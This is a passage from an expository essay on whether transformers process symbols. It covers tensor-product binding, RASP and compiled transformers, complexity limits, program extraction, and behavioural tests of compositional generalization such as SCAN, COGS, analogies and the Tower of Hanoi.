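The tensor product of a word and a role is the table of every number in the word's vector times every number in the role's vector. Here the rows belong to the word and the columns to the role. For "cats chase dogs", the code is cats-times-subject plus dogs-times-object:

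$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For "dogs chase cats", it is dogs-times-subject plus cats-times-object:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two sentences now have different codes. To recover the subject, multiply the matrix by the subject's role vector:

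$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\text{cats},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\text{dogs}$$

A network can also operate on the whole structure at once. Multiplying either code on the right by the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps the subject and object. The same multiplication works for any two words, so it depends only on the sentence's structure, much like the rule in the family program.

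In general, if filler *f*ᵢ occupies role *r*ᵢ (both written as column vectors), the code for the structure is

$$T=\sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\top}$$

Recovery needs a vector *u*ᵢ for each role whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other role. Then

$$T u_i=\sum_j f_j\,(r_j\cdot u_i)=f_i$$

Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. In the example, *u* is the role vector itself because the two roles are at right angles and have length 1. If object were (1, 1) instead, multiplying the code for "cats chase dogs" by the subject's role vector would give (1, 1), a mixture of cats and dogs. Multiplying by *u* = (1, −1), which has a dot product of 1 with subject and 0 with object, would give (1, 0), the vector for cats.

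The drawback is that the table can be large. Ten linearly independent roles need vectors of at least ten numbers each, so with fillers of 1,000 numbers the table has at least 10,000 entries. McCoy and colleagues use a version that passes the table through a linear transformation, which can shrink it. They also note that recovery can be highly accurate in practice even when the roles are not quite independent.

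With role vectors as simple as those in the example, the table is a set of labelled slots, with the subject in the first column and the object in the second. A programmer can divide up a transformer's residual stream in the same way, reserving some of the numbers at each position for the token, some for its place in the text, and some for intermediate results. What the transformer can compute then depends on what its layers can do with the contents of these slots.

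### A programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced a small programming language, RASP, to describe what a transformer can compute in principle. Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value for each input position. A program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their indices (0, 1, 2 and so on), and builds others using operations that match the parts of a transformer.

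*Elementwise* operations compute a new value at each position from the values already there, as a transformer's feed-forward networks do. *Select* compares the "key" at every position with the "query" at every position and records which pairs match. *Aggregate* then averages the values at the selected positions. Together, select and aggregate perform the function of an attention head.

This program reverses its input:

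```
opposite = length - indices - 1
flip     = select(indices, opposite, ==)
reverse  = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On the input "hey", the variables take these values:

| Variable | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tokens | h | e | y |
| indices | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| length | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| opposite | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| reverse | y | e | h |

Position 0 has the query 2, which matches the index of "y", so it receives "y". Nothing in a transformer supplies the length directly, so the program has to compute it. It marks the initial position with 1 and the others with 0, averages the marks over all positions to get 1/3, and takes the reciprocal to get 3. Computing the length uses one attention head, and the flip uses another in a later layer, so the program needs two layers with one head each.

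The program never refers to any particular letter, so it would reverse "qzx" by the same steps. In that sense it is the kind of operation over variables that Marcus thought abstraction requires. Weiss and colleagues also wrote programs for sorting, counting and checking that brackets balance.

RASP leaves out operations that a transformer cannot perform, most importantly loops whose number of repetitions depends on the input. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and applies each layer once for every token it produces.

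### From programs to weights

Weiss and colleagues worked out how many layers and heads a program needs, but not the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a compiler, Tracr, that produces the weights. Tracr builds a graph of how the variables depend on each other and lists every value each could take. It turns elementwise operations into feed-forward networks, which act as lookup tables or approximate a curve with straight segments, and turns each select–aggregate pair into an attention head. It then arranges these components into layers, gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, and fills in the weight matrices.

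One example program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the input, one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the answer, so anyone can read the program's state from these numbers at any layer.

Tracr shows that weights exist that make a transformer run these programs, but not that training would find such weights or that any trained language model contains them. The compiled models are also more limited than Newell and Simon's symbol systems. Tracr needs a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length to list the possible values, so a compiled program cannot take in a symbol that its programmer left out of the vocabulary.

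We also should not expect a trained model to look so tidy. When Lindner and colleagues trained a projection to compress compiled models into fewer dimensions, the models dropped unnecessary variables and stored less important ones in overlapping directions. The compressed models still ran the program approximately.

Researchers mostly use compiled transformers to check interpretability methods, since they know the right answer in advance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses them this way and also converts them into transformers whose weights are distributed more like those of trained models.

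### In-context learning as symbol processing

A language model can often pick up a pattern from a single example in its prompt and apply it to new material, without any change to its weights. This is in-context learning, and it looks a lot like variable binding. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, set out to show exactly how a transformer could do it. Their main example, written here with arrows, is:

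- B C V D E → D E V B C
- F G V J K L → ?

The answer is J K L V F G. The pattern is *x* V *y* → *y* V *x*, where *x* and *y* stand for strings of any length. The symbols mean nothing, so knowledge of English doesn't help.

Smolensky and colleagues' solution uses an idea from symbolic AI, the production system. This is a program made of condition–action rules, called productions. When the contents of a shared workspace meet a rule's condition, the rule changes the workspace. Several well-known theories of human cognition take this form. In their design, each layer of the transformer carries out one production. Matching a query against the keys tests the condition, and the resulting value vector performs the action by overwriting one or more slots in the residual stream.

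The program begins by parsing the prompt. V occurs in both the example and the new question, so it must be a fixed part of the pattern, and whatever lies on either side of it must be the value of a variable. The parser writes its conclusions into slots at each position. For the new question, the slots end up like this:

| Slot | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | F | G | V | J | K | L |
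| Field | *x* | *x* | V | *y* | *y* | *y* |
| Starts its field? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |

Two operations then generate the answer. One starts a new field by checking which field comes next in the example's answer, finding that field in the new question, and copying its first symbol. The example's answer begins with *y*, so this produces J. The other continues a field by finding the most recently written symbol in the new question and copying the symbol after it. This produces K and then L, which completes *y*. In the example's answer, V and then *x* come after *y*, so the program writes V, F and G.

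Continuing a field requires only an induction head, an attention pattern that Olsson and colleagues found in trained transformers in 2022. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came next. Starting a new field is more abstract because the program has to match on a role, "the field after *y*", and the symbols that fill that role differ between the example and the question.

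The resulting network has 29 layers and no learned weights. Smolensky and colleagues tested it on 1,000 prompts from each of four sets, including prompts with unfamiliar symbols, longer strings and more variables, and it got all of them right. They also proved that their programming language is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation a computer can perform.

The proof depends on letting the network repeat a block of layers until a stopping condition holds. Standard transformers can't do this, and RASP excludes such loops. The network also differs from ordinary language models in that each head reads from a single position, there are no feed-forward networks, and each new position receives the whole residual stream of the last one, whereas a language model passes on only the chosen token. One parsing rule also lets a position read from a later one, so that the V in the example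 can be marked because of the V in the question. Some of these differences may be easy to work around, but the proof shows what a modified transformer can do and does not establish the same for GPT-4 or its successors.

Smolensky and colleagues say they address what transformers can compute, not what they learn. They hope researchers will find similar mechanisms in trained models, which they say would vindicate symbolic theory. Their appendix shows that the program works just as well with tensor products whose role vectors spread every variable across the whole residual stream. So failing to find separate slots in a trained model isn't evidence that it has no variables.

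### What a fixed number of layers rules out

The mathematical limits on transformers depend heavily on how one idealizes the model. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers with hard attention, in which each head reads from a single position, cannot check whether brackets of two kinds are properly nested, as in "([])", for inputs of every length. Yet Weiss and colleagues solve the problem for any number of bracket kinds, with a fixed number of layers and heads, in RASP, their programming language for modeling transformers. RASP can average over many positions, which lets it count. But it also assumes exact arithmetic for inputs of any length, which no physical computer can provide.

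A more realistic idealization allows averaging but limits the transformer's numerical precision. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied transformers in which the number of bits used for each value grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which is about enough to count the tokens. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) report in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that any such transformer can be written as a formula in first-order logic with majority quantifiers. The formula's size does not depend on the input's length, and it can use statements such as "most positions hold an *a*" as well as "some position holds an *a*".

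Some simple-looking tasks seem to be beyond any such formula. One is to work out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a long list of swaps between two cups, which requires combining all the swaps in order. This problem is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, while such formulas can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. If the two classes differ, as complexity theorists generally believe, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the cup problem for lists of every length in a single pass.

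This limit is easy to overstate, because a transformer doesn't have to process the swaps one at a time. It could merge neighbouring pairs of swaps into single rearrangements, then merge the results in the same way, repeatedly. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so a modest lookup table could handle each merger, and ten rounds would cover 1,024 swaps. A deep model could therefore be right on every list it is likely to be given. The theorem implies that for any fixed depth the method fails at some length, whereas a short program with a loop can handle a list of any length.

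### What writing out steps adds

A language model can carry out a loop by writing down intermediate results. If it is tracking cups as they are swapped, for example, it can write down their order after each swap. A few layers can then compute each new line, which depends only on the previous line and the next swap. The number of layers is fixed, but the model runs them again for every token, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text.

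Writing intermediate steps greatly enlarges the class of problems a transformer can solve. Pérez and colleagues proved in 2021 that hard-attention transformers are Turing-complete if they can generate text without limit and compute with unlimited precision. A transformer can imitate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, by writing one token per step that records the machine's state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. The transformer can add up the moves to find the current place on the tape and use attention to retrieve whatever the machine last wrote there. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that, with limited precision and a slightly generalized form of normalization, transformers that write a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time.

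Written steps also help with the accumulation of small errors that limitivism predicts. Inside the model, a vector for "cup 3" may be slightly off. Once the model writes "3", the next pass starts from the exact vector for that token. A digital computer does much the same when it resets its voltages. Small errors in the vector therefore don't grow from line to line, though a wrong token stays wrong.

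The transformer has this extra power only in combination with a text that it can write and reread, so it is debatable how much of the credit belongs to the network. This resembles the old connectionist account of long multiplication, in which the person recognizes patterns and the symbols are on the paper. A defender of symbolic AI could reply that Newell and Simon's symbol systems also consist of a processor and a memory, and that their definition does not require the memory to be inside the processor.

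### Why a possible program may not be learned

All these theorems show that suitable weights exist. Training has to find them, and it selects for weights that do well on the training examples, whether or not they implement the intended program. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) notes that RASP can express functions that a transformer could represent in theory but would have difficulty learning.

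In small experiments, Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks, using the number of layers and heads that their program for each task called for. The best model for each task scored at least 96%, and most scored above 99.5%. But the attention patterns clearly matched the program only for one counting task, and partly matched it for reversal. In the reversal model, the head in the later layer did just what the program's "flip" step does, but the earlier head computed the input's length in some other way.

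On sorting, the trained models differed even more from the RASP program. The program needs two layers, but models with one layer still averaged 99% accuracy. They apparently took advantage of the small alphabet, counting how often each letter occurred and working out the order from the counts. That algorithm works well for a small alphabet, but it isn't the program's. When Weiss and colleagues also trained models to reproduce the RASP programs' attention patterns on sorting and two other tasks, the models learned the patterns and scored above 99%. So the models could represent the intended solutions, but ordinary training did not particularly favor them.

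Smolensky and colleagues' pattern task shows a much more damaging gap. They trained three small transformers from scratch on about 280,000 prompts. The models scored between 86% and nearly 100% on new prompts of a familiar kind. On prompts with symbols they had seen in training only in trivial one-symbol copying exercises, all three scored below 1%, whereas the hand-built network made no mistakes. They scored 63–71% on longer strings and 18–33% on prompts with more variables. The models seem to have learned to rearrange particular symbols rather than symbols in general. Broader training probably helps. In September 2024, GPT-4 got 75 out of 100 ordinary prompts right with no special training on the task, though the prompts' vocabulary was hardly new to it.

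*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposes RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, to predict which programs training will find. The conjecture is that if a task has a short RASP-L program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also get longer ones right. This makes sense if training tends to find simple solutions, since a short program that works at one length usually works at all of them. But the conjecture leaves open whether the successful models contain the program.

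### Extracting programs from trained transformers

Huang and colleagues tested this by working in the opposite direction to the compiler, from trained model to program. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers on inputs of up to about 50 tokens, tested them on inputs of 51 to 150, and then translated each model into a variant of RASP that keeps the graded attention weights of real transformers.

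The translation alone proves very little, because Huang and colleagues show that it is exact for any transformer of this type whose normalization steps can be replaced by linear ones. Every such model is therefore a program in a trivial sense, just as any finite behaviour can be written as a list. One four-layer model that found the most frequent letter in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

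Huang and colleagues tested how far the program could be shortened. They removed parts of it, checked whether the output changed, and replaced learned matrices with simple operations such as "select the matching token" where they could. They counted the extraction as a success if the short program matched the model's answers on at least 90% of inputs. The 16-million-line program shrank to three lines, which count the letters and output the most common one. The 56-line translation of a one-layer model trained on the same task shrank to an equivalent program. A model that copied strings without repeated tokens contained an induction head.

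| Tasks | Models that handled longer inputs | Programs extracted | Models that did not | Programs extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This is good evidence that training can produce short programs, and that models which generalize to longer inputs often contain them. It is weaker evidence about the models that failed to generalize. They may contain no short program, as Huang and colleagues believe, or they may contain one that the method cannot extract. The method probably missed a program for some of the five formal languages where extraction failed despite good generalization. Some of the extracted programs also aren't very symbolic. The sorting program still relies on a learned matrix of graded preferences, with the highest values for numbers slightly larger than the current one.

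The models were tiny, and each learned a single artificial task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be reduced to a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. They find it plausible that language models contain short subprograms for particular tasks, and cite the induction heads that others have found in these models, but they leave testing this to future work.

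## Tests of whether models generalize by rule

Huang and colleagues could extract programs from their transformers because each one was tiny and did a single task. Much of the evidence about full-sized language models comes from behavioural tests. Researchers give a model unfamiliar problems that are no harder to solve by rule than familiar ones, and check whether it still gets them right.

### How the tests work

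In some tests, the model learns every part of a small language from training data that leaves out certain combinations of the parts, and is then tested on those combinations. If it has learned that "*x* twice" means doing *x* two times, it should be able to handle a verb it has never seen combined with "twice". Other tests change details that are irrelevant to the rule, such as the names in an arithmetic problem, and compare the model's accuracy before and after the change.

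Writing new sentences is not enough to show that a language model generalizes by rule. GPT-2 usually writes new sentences, and Griffiths and colleagues report that it produces new word sequences at about the same rate as human writers. But errors are often new too. For example, "The dog are barking" would probably count as novel. Griffiths and colleagues reply that models' new sentences mostly obey the rules of syntax, which is evidence of productivity, though factual errors suggest that this productivity extends less well to meaning. A model writing freely can also stay close to its training data, whereas in a test the researcher chooses the sentence.

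Even a good test doesn't establish how a model gets its answers. A model can succeed because its training data covered the supposedly new cases, or because a simpler method works on them. For example, the one-layer transformers that sorted letters scored 99% by counting them rather than using the sorting program. A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to rules, just as most people who know long multiplication would get a 20-digit product wrong without paper.

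In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) rank the kinds of evidence that a network generalizes by rule. They place accuracy on a standard benchmark lowest, tests that vary one aspect of a problem's structure at a time higher, and recovery of an explicit grammar from the network's internals highest. They argue that behaviour can reveal failures to apply a rule but cannot establish that the network has one. A failure is informative only if the tester can rule out other causes, such as the length of the answer.

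### SCAN and COGS

The best-known test of the first sort is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built from 20,910 commands in a miniature language. The network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump around right", for example, becomes

RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the usual design for language before transformers. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. The networks did much worse when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. In one experiment, they saw "jump" only by itself but saw the other verbs in every construction ("run twice", "walk around left"). The best network got 1.2% of commands such as "jump twice" right. In another experiment, the networks trained on commands that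 needed at most 22 actions and were tested on commands that needed 24 to 48. The best score was 20.8%.

The pattern of errors is more informative than these totals. When Lake and Baroni held out "turn left" instead of "jump", the best score was 90.3%. The networks had never seen "turn left twice", but they had produced the left-turn action in many other commands, such as "walk left". Even so, one network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". When Lake and Baroni added some longer "jump" commands to the training data, accuracy rose gradually, from 38.3% with 8 different commands to 88.4% with 32. A system that already had a rule for "twice" would have needed to learn only the meaning of "jump".

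Lake and Baroni concede that a network that sees "jump" only in isolation may have no evidence that it is the same sort of word as "walk". In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found that SCAN does not always capture the kind of generalization its designers had in mind. When they reversed the task, so that networks had to work out the command from the actions, models that did well on the original did not necessarily do well.

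Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, brought the test closer to English. The network reads a sentence and writes its meaning as a logical formula. "A cat smiled" becomes

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

which states that there is a cat, x₁, and a smiling event, x₂, whose agent is the cat. In the training data, the word "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake." The test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog." Other test sentences have new structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than any in training. Small transformers and recurrent networks scored 96–99% on ordinary new sentences but only 16–35% on the held-out combinations. Scores also varied by 6–8 percentage points (one standard deviation) between runs that differed only in their random starting point. So the same training data could lead the same design to noticeably different ways of generalizing.

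Some of the difficulty came from the notation. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the formulas that strongly affect scores. Kim and Linzen number each entity by the position of its word in the sentence, so a network could get the meaning right but still write the wrong formula because it miscounted the words.

### Practice at combining

Training on one fixed language puts little pressure on a network to separate the words from the rules. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used meta-learning to add that pressure. They trained a small transformer on 100,000 miniature languages, each with its own meanings and rules. For each language, the network was given up to 14 examples and then tested on new combinations. Memorizing the meaning of a word such as "dax" didn't help, because the word meant something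 else in the next language.

Lake and Baroni also taught one such language to people. "Dax" stands for a red circle and "lug" for a blue one. "Fep" repeats the preceding colour three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. The rules can be combined, so "dax fep kiki lug" is blue, red, red, red. The 25 participants who passed the attention checks answered correctly 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time.

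The two figures are close partly because Lake and Baroni trained the network to make people's typical errors about as often as people do. When they always took the network's most probable answer, the most systematic run got every answer right, which is more striking because the network had only 1.4 million parameters and no built-in symbolic parts.

A variant of the method also nearly solved the tests of new words and new word combinations in SCAN and COGS:

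| Test | Ordinary transformer | With meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN: new uses of "jump" | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| SCAN: known words in the new combination "around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
| SCAN: known words in the new combination "opposite right" | 0% | 99.94% |
| COGS: familiar words in new roles | 93.92% | 99.13% |

The ordinary transformer scored 94% on COGS without meta-learning, far above the scores of 2020. Unlike the 94%, the 2020 scores included the new sentence structures, but those made up only three of the 21 types of test item, too few to explain the gap. Much of the original failure was therefore probably due to how Kim and Linzen set up and trained their networks.

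However, the meta-learned network got everything wrong on SCAN's longer action sequences and COGS's new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the tasks the network was trained on.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) reports that the network behaves unsystematically even within Lake and Baroni's own set-up. Willkomm and colleagues then ran further tests on a retrained copy of the network. It scored 95.2% on the standard test, but 178 of the 200 test languages used a combination of rule types that had occurred in training. To test whether the network could combine rules it had learned, they gave it a rule *f*, which reverses the order of its parts, and a rule *g*, which keeps the order. The examples showed the two rules separately and together, and the network could reproduce them all.

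The model still failed on chains of three. With the rules listed in one order, it got none of the *f*–*g*–*f* chains right. But when Willkomm and colleagues asked about the inner part and the outer step in separate questions, it answered both correctly 98.8% of the time. About 80% of its wrong answers to the whole chain matched the result of *f*–*f*–*f*.

This is strong evidence that the network's high score did not come from applying rules in general. Ignorance of either rule cannot explain the failure, and neither can length, since the network got *f*–*f*–*f* chains of the same length right every time. But nobody has tested people on these chains, and the network is tiny compared with a language model. Willkomm and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that larger models have a similar weakness, hidden by the variety of their training data.

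### Sensitivity to frequency

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next word of ordinary text. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) predicted that this training would affect even tasks in which probability should be irrelevant. When they asked GPT-4 to reverse lists of words, it was 97% accurate if the right answer was a likely sentence, but only 53% if the right answer was an unlikely string of words. The RASP program for reversal would treat both kinds of list identically.

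Accuracy also depends on how common the task is. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is often used online to hide spoilers and occurs over 100 times as often in internet text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded shifts of 13 well and shifts of 12 poorly, though the two are equally hard. On Pig Latin, a children's word game, it scored 42% with the usual rules and 23% with a rare variant.

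McCoy and colleagues explain these effects with Bayes' rule. A language model favours outputs that are probable given the input, and

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The last factor is how common the output is as a piece of text. If a model knew exactly which list each answer reversed, the factor before it would be zero for every output except the correct one, and commonness would make no difference. So the 44-point gap suggests that GPT-4 was often unsure which output the rule gave. Limitivism predicts this kind of failure, because it depends on how common the output is, which a symbolic program would ignore.

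Another possible reading is that a model has a working procedure for reversal, but its tendency to write likely sentences sometimes overrides that procedure. Similarly, someone who knows how to copy a text may correct a deliberate mistake in it without noticing. McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare cases are harder for language models, and they note that prompting a model to work step by step can raise its accuracy substantially.

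The GPT-4 they tested dates from 2023. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeats many of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained specifically to reason. o1 did much better but showed the same qualitative patterns. Neither set of scores can be used to estimate the size of the effect in models from late 2026.

### New numbers and new alphabets

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) tests whether models can still solve school arithmetic problems after small changes. If a problem about Tom's 12 apples becomes one about Priya's 17 pears, the reasoning is the same. Willkomm and colleagues cite sharp drops in accuracy from this kind of change. A drop may mean the model had partly memorized the original problem, but new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. A drop from changing only the names would be much stronger evidence of memorization, because the arithmetic stays the same.

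Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, note that people did better on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, than on the 2024 one, while models did worse. One explanation is that the models' training data included the 2024 problems.

One such dispute concerns letter-string analogies. If "a b c" changes to "a b d", most people say that "i j k" should change to "i j l", replacing the last letter with its successor. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or exceeded people on several sorts of analogy, including these. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then used a shuffled alphabet in the same kind of problem. If the order is m, q, a, t, z, for example, "m q a" should change to "m q t". The accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply, while people did about as well as before.

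The models may have failed because they didn't take in the new alphabet. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tests this by asking models for the letter after a given one, and they usually answered correctly. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that language models can solve the shuffled problems too. They got better results by letting a model run code for auxiliary steps such as counting. This is a reasonable way to separate seeing the analogy from counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, but because the code handles those steps, the result does not show that the network could solve the whole problem alone.

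*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five recent models on Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet problems. The relevant letters were next to each other in the shuffled alphabet in half of the problems and two places apart in the other half.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99.17% | 97.33% |
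| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

In an earlier study, people scored 51.5% on the harder version. The best model has therefore overcome the weakness Lewis and Mitchell found, at least on this test. Letting GPT-5.4 reason more raised its score with neighbouring letters from 89% to 99%, so part of its success comes from extended reasoning.

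These results still don't establish that GPT-5.4 has a general rule for successors. Long and colleagues used only one shuffled alphabet and six types of problem, and similar problems had been public for at least two years. Low scores are just as hard to interpret. People who score 51.5% surely understand "the next letter but one", but they lose count or stop trying. GLM-5.3 may have scored 29.5% for similar reasons or for quite different ones.

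### The Tower of Hanoi

In 2025 the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle, became central to the argument. It has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short recursive rule solves it for any number of disks. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, then moves the *n* − 1 on top of it. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

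Shojaee and colleagues, at Apple, gave this and three other puzzles to models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models did well on small versions but failed on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, their accuracy dropped sharply beyond about eight disks and eventually fell to zero. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they were well short of their length limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned to solve problems in a way that generalizes. Belle and Marcus cite the study as a reason to pair language models with separate symbolic solvers.

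One objection was that the models had to write out every move. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that when the prompt asked for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. The solution itself has 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000 tokens, fewer than two per move, so failure at that size was inevitable. But this doesn't explain the failures at nine or ten disks, since even ten disks left more than 60 tokens per move.

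Writing the program also doesn't show that a model can follow it. The recursive solution appears in many programming textbooks, so a model could reproduce it from memory, and the interpreter that runs the program, rather than the model, generates the moves. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, also dismisses a widely shared critique of the Apple study, apparently this one, as an AI-generated joke full of errors. That is a reason to check the critique's claims, but its calculation about 15 disks is correct.

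A more serious problem is that small errors build up over many moves, as they do over a long chain of inferences. Suppose that a model knows the rule but slips on one move in a thousand, and that one slip spoils the solution. Its chance of completing the puzzle is then

$$0.999^{\,2^n-1}$$

which is about 77% for eight disks, 36% for ten and 2% for twelve. The curve looks like a sudden collapse, but the model is just as reliable on every move as before. So the drop in accuracy alone cannot distinguish a model without the rule from one that applies it slightly unreliably. The shrinking amount of reasoning is better evidence that something else went wrong, because random slips would not make a model write less.

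Another puzzle, River Crossing, was flawed. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some starting positions had no solution. With a boat for three, the crossing is impossible for six or more pairs, so a model's failure in those cases is no evidence about its reasoning.

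Marcus regards a comparison published in February 2026 as vindication of the Apple study. Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University tested robot-control models, which take in images and language and output movements, on the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. The best model succeeded 34% of the time with three blocks, and none solved the puzzle with four. A hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks and 78% with four, though it had not seen the four-block version before. It also used far less energy.

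This is good evidence for using a planner in a robot, but weaker evidence about rules in language models, because a robot can fail by misjudging where a block is or by dropping it. Marcus also grants that the hybrid was built for the purpose. Its planner already had the rules of the game, so it didn't need to discover them.

### Logic and belief in people

Many of these tests take it for granted that a system with rules would ignore the content of a problem. People don't. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, give two arguments with the same form:

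- All students read, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays.
- All students read, and some readers are professors, so some students are professors.

Both arguments are invalid, because the readers who write essays, or who are professors, might not include any students. People often accept the first but are much less likely to accept the second. In one classic experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

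Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems of this sort and gave them to people and to several language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. People and models were both more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. The arguments that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models. On easier problems, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, both were highly accurate and content made little difference.

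They also used the Wason selection task, in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the person must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The answer is D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose D and 3. In an earlier study, even academic mathematicians got fewer than half of such abstract problems right. But if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", many more people correctly choose "beer" and "16". Most of the models also did better with realistic rules.

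These models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well be less affected by content. The finding that content affects people's reasoning is decades old and consistent across many tasks. If sensitivity to content proved that a system had no rules, people would have none either. Some connectionists would welcome that conclusion. A defender of symbols can answer that people have the rules but sometimes let beliefs override them. They would then have to allow the same defence for language models.

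Models and people can also reach similar scores through different processes. The larger models generally did better than people on the Wason task, and their errors followed a different pattern. The errors of Lake and Baroni's network also differed from people's. Its overall accuracy was within two percentage points of theirs, but 56% of its errors came from translating each word into exactly one colour, compared with 24% of people's errors.

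## Whether internal representations are discrete

Researchers can also look for symbols inside a model, starting with whether its representations are discrete. A symbolic program stores "Ann" or "Ben", never a value partway between them. A transformer's vectors can vary continuously, but training may lead the network to use them almost as if they could take only a few values.

### How a continuous network can act like a switch

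The sigmoid function, which keeps a unit's output between 0 and 1, shows how a unit with continuous output can act almost like a discrete one. Raising the input from 0.5 to 1 raises the output by about 0.11, but raising the input from 6 to 7 raises the output by less than 0.002. So a unit whose inputs are usually near zero passes on graded information, while a unit whose inputs are usually below −6 or above 6 acts almost like a switch, and small errors in its input barely affect its output.

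Attention has the same property. If a head chooses between two positions with scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, the weight on the first is a sigmoid of the difference:

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}=\sigma(s_1-s_2)$$

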